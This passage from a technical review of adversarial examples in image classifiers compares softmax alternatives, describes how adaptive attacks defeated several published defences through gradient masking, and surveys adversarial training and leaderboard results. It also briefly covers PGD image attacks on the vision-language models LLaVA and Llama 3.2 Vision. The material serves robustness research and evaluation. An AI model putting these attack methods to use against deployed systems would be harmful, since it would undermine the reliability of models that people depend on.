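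Non-robust features are an alternative to aliasing and other architectural causes as an explanation for why so many kinds of model are vulnerable. They can explain why logistic regression is vulnerable and why some networks stayed vulnerable without aliasing. But the five architectures learned different amounts from the same relabelled images, which suggests that architecture may still affect which patterns a network learns.

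Superposition is partly an architectural cause, because it depends on how many units a layer has. It cannot explain adversarial examples in a two-class logistic regression on raw pixels, which has no hidden layer to store features in. In a deep network, superposition and aliasing could act together. Downsampling could let a high-frequency pattern through, and overlapping features could spread its effect to other classes. None of these studies varied both in the same network, so they don't show how much each contributes.

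## Does the softmax output layer make networks easier to attack?

The features a network learns determine its logits, and the softmax turns those logits into probabilities. Some researchers blame the softmax for part of the network's vulnerability to attack, because it makes the network assign every input to a class, even an input that resembles none of the classes. They have proposed several replacements, two of which have since been tested with strong adaptive attacks.

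### What the softmax can and cannot change

If we divide one softmax probability by another, the shared denominator cancels:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{z_i - z_j}.$$

The softmax gives class $i$ a higher probability than class $j$ exactly when $z_i$ is larger than $z_j$, so it keeps the classes in the same order as their logits. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) give the first class a probability of about 0.665, and the logits (20, 10, 0) give it about 0.99995. The predicted label is the same in both cases, but the confidence differs.

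Two classes have equal probabilities exactly where they have equal logits, so the softmax does not move the decision boundary. Removing the softmax from a trained network and reading the label directly from the logits leaves every image with the same margin and the same adversarial examples. So does replacing the softmax with another increasing function applied to each logit, such as the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns a logit into a number between 0 and 1.

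The softmax can therefore affect robustness only indirectly. It is part of the loss, so it influences the weights that training produces. It also determines how confident a network's mistakes look, and it has no output for "don't know". But attackers can also fool models without a softmax layer, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

### Arguments against the softmax

The probabilities have to add up to one, so one can fall only if another rises. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, reason that a classifier without a "don't know" class must give high confidence to whatever remains once it has ruled out the rest. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who tested non-robust features.)

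Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) point out in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker can also make a class look unlikely without removing any evidence for it. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 5 for "cat" and −5 for "potato". If the attacker raises the potato logit to 10 without changing the cat logit, the softmax probability of "cat" falls from 99.995% to 0.7%. However, any rule that picks the largest logit would also pick "potato", so the softmax explains only the network's high confidence in that answer.

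Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, criticize the softmax for assigning high confidence to almost all combinations of logits. With two classes, its confidence is below 90% only if the logits differ by less than about 2.2. If both logits can range from −10 to 10, about a fifth of all combinations meet that condition, and the share shrinks as the range grows.

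The regions of high confidence also have no outer limit. Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, show this by rewriting the last layer. Let $f$ be the list of features that enters it and $w_k$ the weights of class $k$, so that the logit is $w_k \cdot f$. Adding the same vector $v$ to every $w_k$ adds the same amount to every logit, which changes no probability. If there are enough features, we can choose $v$ so that all the shifted vectors $Z_k = w_k + v$ have equal lengths. Since

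$$\|f - Z_k\|^2 = \|f\|^2 - 2\,f \cdot Z_k + \|Z_k\|^2,$$

the class with the largest logit is then the one whose $Z_k$ is nearest to $f$. An ordinary softmax network is already a nearest-centre classifier, and the region of each class is a cone that starts at the origin.

For example, take two classes with weights (2, 0) and (0, 1). Adding (0, 1.5) to both gives the centres (2, 1.5) and (0, 2.5), each of length 2.5. An input with features (1, 1) is 1.1 from the first centre and 1.8 from the second, and the softmax gives the first class a probability of 73%. An input with features (10, 10) is far from both centres, at distances of 11.7 and 12.5. It is only slightly nearer the first, but the probability of the first class rises to 99.995%.

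Hess and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change a label. If the features can change by at most $L$ times the length of the perturbation, then moving an image $x$ from class $k$ to class $l$ takes a perturbation $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\| \geq \frac{\|Z_l - Z_k\| - \|f(x+\delta) - Z_l\| - \|f(x) - Z_k\|}{L}.$$

The guarantee is strongest if the centres are far apart and the images lie close to their own centres. The softmax doesn't require images to be close, but an image far from its centre may still have a large margin, even though it loses the guarantee.

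Another complaint is about the training targets. A one-hot target sets the probability of the correct class to 1 and the others to 0. No finite logits can produce these probabilities, so the network can always lower the loss by increasing the correct logit's lead over the others. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this spreads the training images thinly across the feature space. They group images by their correct class and its strongest rival. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form about a million such pairs, and it has about 1.3 million training images, so each group contains fewer than two images on average. They expect dense clusters to help because earlier work found that robust classifiers need more data, and a dense cluster provides more examples in one region.

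Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, connect the growing logits to the margin. A network can reduce its loss by moving the boundary away from nearby examples or by enlarging its weights, which makes the probability change more steeply across the boundary. They observed that softmax networks tend to enlarge their weights. A badly placed boundary then stays where it is because training stalls, as Rozsa and colleagues described. In a linear classifier, very long training would eventually widen the margin anyway, so the argument there is about how slowly the margin widens.

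### Replacing the softmax with sigmoids

Li and colleagues tested the one-sum constraint by training two MNIST networks that differed only in their output and loss. Each had two hidden layers of 200 units. One used a softmax with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The other used a separate sigmoid for each class, so its ten outputs could add up to anything between 0 and 10. Its binary cross-entropy loss treated each class as a separate yes-or-no question. In both networks, the highest output determined the label.

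Under FGSM attacks, the sigmoid network was less confident than the softmax network. It was also more accurate up to an ε of about 0.1, but less accurate beyond that, with accuracy falling towards zero.

Li and colleagues explain the crossover in two phases. A weak attack mostly lowers the score of the correct class. With a softmax, this raises the score of another class and brings the label closer to changing, while sigmoid scores move independently. A stronger attack mostly raises the score of a wrong class. With a softmax, that score can rise only if other classes lose probability, a restriction sigmoids don't have. This explanation fits the curves, but both output functions preserve the order of the logits. The difference in accuracy must therefore come from the trained weights or from the gradients the attack followed, and testing with a one-step attack can't establish which.

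Verma and Swami compared the same two outputs, softmax and sigmoid, under PGD, a stronger attack. On MNIST, accuracy was 8.2% with the softmax and 9.3% with sigmoids. On CIFAR-10, it was 7.0% with the softmax and 6.0% with sigmoids. The sigmoids did reduce unwarranted confidence. When the MNIST networks were given random static, the sigmoid network's confidence was below 90% on 68.4% of the images, compared with only 27.0% for the softmax network.

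They predicted that sigmoids would also make confident adversarial examples harder to find. Their network divides each sigmoid by the sum of all the sigmoids, so the results can still serve as probabilities. In the cat example, raising the potato logit to 10 gives "potato" 99.3% under the softmax but only 50.2% under this rule. They argue that the network must also lower its score for "cat" to be confidently wrong. But lowering the cat logit alone can be enough. If it drops from 5 to −10 while the potato logit stays at −5, both rules give "potato" 99.3%, because sigmoids of strongly negative numbers behave like exponentials. The label changes to "potato" in all of these cases.

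Fleshman and colleagues used separate sigmoids and also required the weights in the final layers to be non-negative. With non-negative weights and features, a feature can only raise a class's score. The restriction would have no effect with a softmax, because adding the same large vector to every class's weights makes them all positive without changing any of the probabilities.

Their idea works well for detecting malicious software. An attacker who wants to keep a program working can often only add harmless-looking content to the file. If no feature can count against the verdict "malicious", adding content doesn't help. These attacks got 95.4% of files past an ordinary detector but only 0.6% past one restricted in this way. The ordinary detector caught the other 4.6% only because its sigmoid output was so close to 1 that the computer rounded it to exactly 1, which left the attack with no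 gradient. Fleshman and colleagues note that an attacker could get around this by replacing the sigmoid with a linear function.

The results were weaker for photographs because an attacker can remove evidence from them as well as add it. Fleshman and colleagues used an iterative gradient attack targeting a chosen wrong class at a chosen confidence. On CIFAR-10, no attack reached a confidence much above 30%, and rejecting every answer with a confidence of 40% or less would have lowered ordinary accuracy by only 1.2 points. But at low confidence the restricted networks were easier to fool than ordinary ones, and on CIFAR-100 the attack then succeeded 99% of the time. Fleshman and colleagues also acknowledge that PGD and another strong attack defeat the image version.

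### The other causes that Li and colleagues tested

Li and colleagues studied the one-sum constraint as one of five possible causes of adversarial examples. They used FGSM throughout because they expected a stronger attack to reduce all the networks to similar accuracies and hide the differences between them.

Li and colleagues tested Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, that linearity causes adversarial examples, by training the same MNIST network with different penalties on large weights. The networks' confidence differed clearly with the penalty, but their accuracy curves kept crossing as the attack grew stronger. Li and colleagues therefore couldn't attribute the loss of accuracy to linearity alone.

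Li and colleagues then tried to remove both linearity and the one-sum constraint, which requires the outputs to add up to one. Their new output layers use a Gaussian function to compare the features with stored patterns, instead of multiplying the features by weights. Under strong FGSM attacks, these networks were much more accurate than ordinary ones, and their confidence kept falling as ε grew. Li and colleagues conclude that linearity and the one-sum constraint do more harm together than separately. However, a Gaussian function is almost flat far from its centre, so these layers could also have weakened the gradients that FGSM relies on.

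A third possible cause is that networks connect all the regions they assign to a class. If a few training images lie far from the rest of their class, the network may connect them through narrow "bridges" across areas with little training data. Li and colleagues trained ten small CIFAR-10 networks and identified the training images that all ten consistently got wrong. A larger network trained without those images was more accurate under attack, but slightly less accurate on ordinary images, than one trained on everything. They also trained a network after removing the same number of images at random, to check whether the smaller dataset explained the difference. They never located any bridges, and Nakkiran's experiment with wrong labels suggests a simpler explanation, that fitting unusual or mislabelled images distorts the boundary.

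The fourth cause is the number of classes. Li and colleagues trained nine MNIST classifiers, the first on zeros and ones and the last on all ten digits. Robustness fell as classes were added, even with the total number of training images fixed at 10,000. With more classes, an attacker who will accept any wrong label has more decision boundaries to choose from.

The last is the geometry of the data, which Li and colleagues measured by the distance between classes relative to the distance within them. They trained ResNet-50 networks on three tasks, each with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class:

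- telling apart photo-editing styles, where the classes contain the same scenes with different colours;
- recognising the contents of ordinary ImageNet photographs;
- sorting random static into 11 bands of brightness.

The classes are closest together, relative to their spread, in the first task and furthest apart in the last. Robustness increased in the same order, and it fell when the researchers made the brightness bands overlap. Neighbouring bands are about 23 brightness levels apart, so a classifier that measures average brightness has an L∞ margin of nearly 12 levels, more than the usual attack budget of 8. But in the first task, a small change of colour may actually turn one editing style into another, in which case the network isn't making a mistake.

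Li and colleagues concluded that geometric factors tend to be the more direct causes of adversarial examples, and that statistical factors magnify the effect, especially by giving the wrong labels high confidence. The sigmoid experiment supports the claim about confidence, but the evidence for the claim about geometry comes mostly from comparisons between different tasks. These comparisons show that some tasks are easier to solve robustly than others, but they don't explain why a network falls short of the margin its task allows.

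### Softer training targets

If one-hot targets cause the trouble, a simple remedy is to soften them. Two well-known ways of doing so can produce gradient masking.

Papernot and other researchers proposed defensive distillation in 2016. The defender first trains a network with its logits divided by a constant $T$, called the temperature, then trains a second network on the first one's probabilities instead of one-hot labels, again at temperature $T$. After training, the defender sets the temperature back to 1.

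That last step multiplies the scaled logits by $T$, which can make the gradient vanish, as in Croce and Hein's example. Tramèr and colleagues note that dividing the logits by a large constant is a simple way to break the defence, as Carlini and Wagner reported in 2016. Rescaling removes no adversarial examples, so only the softer labels could have moved the decision boundary.

Label smoothing trains a single network with softened targets. With ten classes, it might replace the correct class's target of 1 with 0.91 and each 0 with 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln(0.91/0.01)$, or about 4.5, so making the logits ever larger no longer keeps reducing the loss.

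It can also mislead an attack. The gradient of the training loss with respect to each logit is the difference between the predicted probability and the target. If the network matches the smoothed targets exactly, every difference is zero and an attack that uses this loss has no direction to follow. An attacker can use the ordinary cross-entropy loss instead, whose gradient at that point is

$$\nabla_x L = -0.09\,\nabla_x z_y + 0.01\sum_{i \neq y}\nabla_x z_i.$$

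This isn't zero, but it gives all nine wrong classes equal weight. Suppose an ordinary network gives the correct class 99%, the most likely wrong class 0.9% and the other eight classes 0.1% between them. The gradient then points mostly towards that most likely wrong class. With smoothed targets, the first steps of an attack may push towards all nine wrong classes, even if only one boundary is close. An attacker can avoid this by targeting each wrong class separately and keeping whichever attempt succeeds.

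Label smoothing may still change the network's parameters in a way that moves the decision boundary. To test this, researchers would have to use an attack that doesn't depend on how the loss weights the wrong classes.

### Output codes

Verma and Swami replaced the one-hot targets with longer codes borrowed from communications engineering. Each class gets a code of 16, 32 or 64 values, each either 1 or −1, and the network chooses the class whose code best matches its outputs. Any two classes differ in eight positions in the 16-bit code, compared with only two in a one-hot code, so up to three outputs can have the wrong sign without making another class the closest match.

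That protection helps against random errors, but a single perturbation can flip many outputs at once if they depend on the same features. Verma and Swami therefore split the code among separate networks that share no weights. The table gives the accuracies they reported under PGD.

| Output | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| 16-bit code, one network | 42.1% | 9.9% |
| One-hot code with sigmoids, several networks | 38.2% | 10.0% |
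| 16-bit code, several networks | 92.9% | 51.5% |
| 32-bit code, several networks | 89.8% | 57.4% |
| 64-bit code, several networks | – | 60.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the code and the division into separate networks each helped little alone, but together they appeared to beat Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which scored 47.0% in the same test.

Verma and Swami plotted accuracy against the perturbation limit ε and took the fall in accuracy towards zero as crucial evidence that the robustness was real. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same plot. At an ε of 0.5, an attacker can turn any MNIST digit into a uniform grey square, yet the reported accuracy was nearly 40%, so the attack had evidently failed to find perturbations that must exist.

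Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to the code that computes the outputs. It applies a sigmoid, takes the logarithm, passes the result through a softmax and takes another logarithm to compute the loss. Rounding errors in these steps spoil the gradient. For their attack, they removed the final sigmoids and the first logarithm and used a loss based on the gap between scores. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 20% at an ε of 0.031. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, restarted each attempt five times and kept any adversarial example that appeared during the attack. Accuracy fell below 5%, compared with the reported 57%.

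### Classifying by the nearest centre

Pang and colleagues kept the idea of a nearest-centre classifier but fixed the centres before training, as far apart as possible. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss measures how far the features $g(x)$ of an image are from the centre $\mu_y$ of its class:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|g(x) - \mu_y\|^2.$$

Unlike the softmax loss, the Max-Mahalanobis center loss is lowest at a definite point for each class, so the features of each class gather in a dense cluster. Pang and colleagues reported that it significantly improved robustness, "even under strong adaptive attacks".

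Tramèr and colleagues disagreed that the original tests had been adaptive. The standard attack applies the softmax to the negative distances to the centres, treating them as logits. Tramèr's team found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the rest near −200, which reminded them of distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%, which was already a sign of masking.

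The final attack left out the softmax. It minimised $\|g(x) - \mu_i\|^2$ for each wrong class $i$, which pulled the features directly towards that class's centre. The slope of this loss with respect to the features is steepest when they are far from the target, where the softmax loss had become flat. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at an ε of 0.031, so the dense clusters had not kept images away from the boundary.

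The Gauss network of Hess and colleagues is similar, but uses the average features of each class as its centre. After ordinary training, they train the network further to bring each image's features close to the centre of its class. The network's confidence in class $k$ is $\exp(-\|f(x) - C_k\|^2)$, where $C_k$ is the centre of that class. The confidences needn't add up to one, and if all ten are below 0.1, the network treats the image as an outlier.

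In six runs on CIFAR-10, Hess and colleagues found a successful one-pixel attack for 33% to 52% of images with softmax networks, but for only 5% to 18% with Gauss networks. Ordinary accuracy barely changed. On MNIST, the Gauss network also lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM. Neither attack was designed for Gauss networks. A Gauss network's confidence in a distant class is almost zero and almost flat, so a gradient attack on the confidence would have the same problem as the standard attack on Pang's network. The obvious alternative would be the attack that pulls features towards a wrong centre.

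OpenMax, a method from 2016, adds the missing "don't know" answer to an ordinary network. It compares an input's logits with the average logits of each class. If the input's logits are unusually far from these averages, it moves part of the score to an extra class for unknown inputs. It was designed for objects outside the training classes. For an attacked image of a cat, "unknown" is still wrong, although it may do less harm than a confident wrong answer.

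One attack by Tramèr and colleagues shows how an attacker might approach OpenMax, although OpenMax was not among the thirteen defences they attacked. The attack targeted a CIFAR-10 classifier combined with a detector of suspicious inputs. They perturbed an image until its internal features matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and this succeeded every time. A method that judges inputs by their logits would detect nothing unusual if the logits matched those of an ordinary image.

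### A polynomial alternative

Wang and Loog trace the softmax's overconfidence to its exponentials. Their softRmax uses inverse squared distances instead:

$$p_i = \frac{1/\|z - e_i\|^2}{\sum_k 1/\|z - e_k\|^2},$$

where $e_i$ is the one-hot code of class $i$. For inputs far from all the training data, the distances become nearly equal and so do the probabilities. With two classes and logits (10, 0), the softmax gives the first class 99.995% and softRmax gives it 55%.

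SoftRmax also preserves the order of the logits. Since $\|z - e_i\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2z_i + 1$, the nearest one-hot code is the one for the largest logit. Any improvement in the margin must therefore come from training. Wang and Loog argue that training does improve the margin, because the logits have to end up close to a one-hot code, so the network can't lower its loss by enlarging the weights indefinitely and has to move the boundary away from the data instead.

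They give a second reason for the robustness, which is harder to accept. An attack on a softRmax network may push an image further from all the classes, because this raises the loss, but the label doesn't change and the attack fails. For example, with logits (2, 0), softRmax gives the first, correct class a probability of 83%. A small increase in the first logit raises the loss three times as fast as the same increase in the second, so an attacker who follows the gradient begins by strengthening the correct class.

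Wang and Loog say this isn't gradient obfuscation, because the loss is smooth and only its shape is different. But the gradient leads away from an adversarial example that still exists, which is gradient masking by the definition used here. Tramèr and colleagues warn that with losses of this kind, even the input with the highest loss may not be misclassified. An attack that compares the logits directly would avoid the problem.

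In *Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function*, a bachelor's thesis supervised by Loog, Ingendaa (2024) repeated the experiments and added two attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation. SoftRmax improved robustness to attacks with full access to the network but not to attacks without full access. We would expect this pattern if the gain came mostly from misleading gradients, whereas a larger margin should have helped against both kinds of attack. Ingendaa calls for further research before firm conclusions are drawn.

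*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a more recent study of design choices in image classifiers, shows how much the choice of attack matters when comparing robustness, though it did not compare output layers. AutoAttack reduced nearly all the models without robust training to an accuracy below 10%. Two of the design changes in the study appeared to improve robustness under a combination of FGSM and PGD but made no difference under AutoAttack, although the differences weren't statistically significant. Li and colleagues' results for sigmoids and the MNIST results for the Gauss network both come from FGSM alone, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack or the combination of FGSM and PGD.

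## How much robustness does adversarial training give?

The replacements for the softmax mostly lost their apparent robustness once researchers designed attacks for them. Adversarial training has held up much better.

### One training step

When Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, they first added a random amount between −8 and 8 brightness levels to every pixel value in a batch of images. They then ran seven PGD steps and updated the weights. For example, a pixel value of 100 might start at 97. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the value moves through 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, reaches 108 on the sixth step, and stays there on the seventh.

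Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ordinary training needs one gradient per batch, for the weight update. This procedure needs seven more for the attack, so it takes roughly eight times as much computation. FGSM training needs two gradients in total. Durgule used 20 attack steps and averaged the loss on the original and attacked images, which brings the total to about 22.

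The weight update treats the attacked images as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true worst case. Neither condition holds exactly, because ReLUs have kinks and PGD only approximates the worst case. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

Adversarial training lowered their network's accuracy on ordinary test images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Under 20-step PGD, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8%. Attackers without access to the network were less successful, as it classified 64.2% of PGD examples correctly when they were made for an independently trained copy and 86.0% when they were made for an ordinarily trained version.

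### How TRADES changes the loss

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training. The paper splits the robust error into the natural error, which is the share of images the network gets wrong without any attack, and the boundary error, which is the share it gets right but for which an adversarial example exists within the budget. In AutoAttack's evaluation of Mądry and colleagues' network, these are 12.86% and 43.10%, which add up to a robust error of 55.96%.

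TRADES gives each kind of error its own term. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the loss for one image is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}) \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the network's probabilities change under attack, and is zero if they don't change. The constant β sets how much weight the divergence gets.

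Suppose there are two classes, and an attack lowers the probability of the correct one from 90% to 60%. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.31, so weighting the divergence by β = 5 gives a total of about 1.66. Mądry and colleagues' method would use only the loss on the attacked image, 0.51. The divergence penalises a change in the probabilities whether or not the original answer was right, so it adds nothing when the network is wrong about an image but gives the same probabilities before and after the attack.

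The attack inside TRADES uses PGD to maximise the divergence, which requires no label. The divergence is at its minimum at the original image, where its gradient is zero, so the attack must start from a slightly altered image.

A larger β usually raises robust accuracy and lowers ordinary accuracy. But when Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised β from 2 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, robust accuracy fell from 71.22% to 70.69% and ordinary accuracy fell by about two points.

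### Progress on CIFAR-10

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for tracking progress in adversarial robustness. They test networks with AutoAttack and lower a network's score when someone finds a better attack. They exclude networks that use randomness or an optimisation loop to classify, because such designs often hinder gradient attacks without making the network more robust.

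The table shows selected CIFAR-10 entries from the leaderboard on 2 April 2026, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. A WideResNet-94-16 has 94 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design.

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 (TRADES) | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
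| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | from outside CIFAR-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The share of test images that the network classifies correctly but AutoAttack can turn into adversarial examples fell from 43% in the first row to 20% in the last. The last network also has about seven times as many weights as the first, estimated by multiplying the number of layers by the square of the width.

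Much of the gain depends on additional images. The best network trained without any, a WideResNet-34-20 from 2024, reaches 58.09%. A far smaller PreAct-ResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images reaches 58.50%. RobustBench labels both networks "no extra data" because it doesn't count synthetic images as extra.

Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer on different mixes of real and synthetic images. With real images only, it reached 77.16% ordinary accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% synthetic images, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Training on synthetic images alone worked almost as well.

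The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 73.71% network first. Wu and colleagues report a higher 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% ordinary accuracy, for a large vision transformer trained for 10,000 epochs. This is their own measurement, and the April 2026 leaderboard doesn't include it. If an epoch is 50,000 images, their reported speed implies about 43 hours of training on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

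Small gains in measured robustness can disappear under a better attack, as happened with MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an operation to a network after adversarial training. A network with MeanSparse had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls it the most robust CIFAR-10 network on that basis. But an attack that better approximated the added operation's gradient lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, just below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. On a second network, the attack lowered accuracy from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% without MeanSparse.

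Different robust networks fail on some of the same images. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 17 robust networks on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Under attack, 3,319 images were classified correctly by all 17 networks and 2,471 by none. On average, the networks still recognised about 77% of cars but only 27% of cats, which they most often misclassified as dogs.

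### Progress on ImageNet

Croce and colleagues also publish a Model Zoo of downloadable networks. Its ImageNet figures, from May 2026, use an L∞ budget of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget.

| Year | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
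| 2022 | XCiT-L12 (vision transformer) | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| 2023 | Swin-L (vision transformer) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The best network is now more accurate on ordinary images than the ordinarily trained ResNet-50, but it has about 200 million parameters, while the ResNet-50 has about 26 million. The Model Zoo doesn't record which ImageNet networks were trained on extra data, so its figures can't separate the effect of data from that of architecture.

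Much larger training runs produce more robust networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports an L∞ robust accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images. If the perturbation limit was the usual 4/255, that is 11 points above the best network in the Model Zoo.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training, so Bunzel collected published figures for comparison. For the 41 CIFAR-10 L∞ networks with an exact architectural match, accuracy on ordinary images was on average 7.9 points lower than with ordinary training. The average drop was 4.0 points for L2 training on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

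These averages mix old and new methods, and the matched networks differ in more than adversarial training. For example, some of the robust networks were trained on millions of synthetic images, which could hide part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% accuracy on ordinary images, about six points below the best ordinary classifier of any architecture.

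### Outside the training conditions

Adversarial training protects best against the perturbations used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at an L∞ budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets. Durgule's Fashion-MNIST network, trained at 0.1, likewise failed on most images at 0.2.

Networks can be trained at a larger perturbation budget, but the task gets harder. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for a PreAct-ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.95% at the smallest of four perturbation sizes to 11.48% at the largest.

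An attacker who switches to a different norm can make changes that never occurred in training. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can move ten pixel values by about 40 brightness levels each, while L∞ training at 8/255 never moves any value by more than 8. Some protection carries over between norms. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept good accuracy under L2 attacks of size up to 4.5, but they tested this only with PGD, so gradient masking could have inflated the result. The billion-parameter ImageNet network improved on the best earlier L∞-trained networks by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes.

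*Auto-ART* (2026) reports a worst-case gap across norms of 23.5 percentage points, averaged over ten networks. This figure needs some caution because the paper lists one network's robust accuracy as 64.58%, while RobustBench lists it as 60.73%.

Some changes to an image, such as heavy fog, are too large for any small perturbation budget. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog of this kind. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three L∞-robust networks got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. The researchers suggest that spatial frequency may explain the difference. Fog changes an image smoothly over large areas, and adversarially trained networks are more sensitive to such low-frequency changes, as Grabinski's measurements of attacks also suggested.

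Fog is an unusually bad case for adversarial training. Averaged over a standard set of corruptions, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 73.46%, a large L∞-trained one 82.82% and an L2-trained one 88.23%. The benefit is less clear on ImageNet, where an L∞-trained WideResNet-50-2 scores 36.09% and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 39.48%.

### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures are vulnerable to the same attacks. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran PGD on the images given to the open models LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, and scored the models' answers to questions from a standard test set. Both lost accuracy, but Llama 3.2 Vision, which started with lower accuracy, lost less, especially under larger perturbations. A model that starts with lower accuracy also has less to lose, and two models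 are too few to show whether architecture or training made the difference.

Fox and colleagues attacked the released models without retraining them, so their results don't measure the benefits or drawbacks of adversarial training. Adversarial training can be applied to these models directly, but every attack step needs a gradient that passes back through the language model and the image encoder. Training the whole model with seven attack steps would again require eight gradients per batch instead of one, this time for a model with billions of parameters.

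### Two roles in the debate about causes

Some researchers trace adversarial examples to the absence of adversarial training. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers on ordinary images, and Mądry and colleagues note that it often fails to produce robust networks. Adversarial training raises the robust accuracy of WideResNets from 0% to 44% or more, with no new kind of layer. But its absence explains only why nothing pushed the decision boundary away from the images. Another mechanism, such as boundary tilting or reliance on faint patterns, is needed to explain why the boundary was so close in the first place.

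The success of adversarial training is also evidence about the other proposed causes. The network with 73.71% robust accuracy still takes 3,072 input values, reduces the resolution in stages and applies a softmax to its logits. Yet AutoAttack can't find an adversarial example at 8/255 for most CIFAR-10 images, so none of these features can be enough to make most images vulnerable at that size. They could still make robustness harder to learn.

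Adversarial training itself changes some of the possible causes, which makes their role harder to judge. It reduces aliasing and superposition, flattens the decision boundary and makes the useful patterns harder to reverse. A rise in robust accuracy therefore can't show which of these changes mattered, or whether some are only side effects.

On the leaderboard, a WideResNet-70-16 from a 2020 paper reached 57.14% robust accuracy when trained on the CIFAR-10 training images alone, and the same architecture reached 65.87% with additional images from outside the dataset. At least some of the vulnerability that remained after adversarial training therefore came from a shortage of training data, which changing the downsampling or output layer would not directly address.

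## Why does adversarial training stop short?

The most robust network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard still mislabels about 26% of the test images under attack. Researchers have blamed too little training data, overfitting, a conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy, and too little computing power. Some also blame the benchmark, because an attack can change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

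### Robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) worked out how many training examples a simple classification task requires in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each input has $d$ coordinates and a label $y$ of 1 or −1, and equals $y\theta$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate of a class average has magnitude of about 1, but $\sigma$ can be much larger, up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

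One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. With $d$ = 10,000, σ = 5 and every entry of θ equal to 1 or −1, a linear classifier can use that example, multiplied by its label, as its weight vector $w$. Its score for a new input from the positive class averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is wrong less than once in 10,000 cases.

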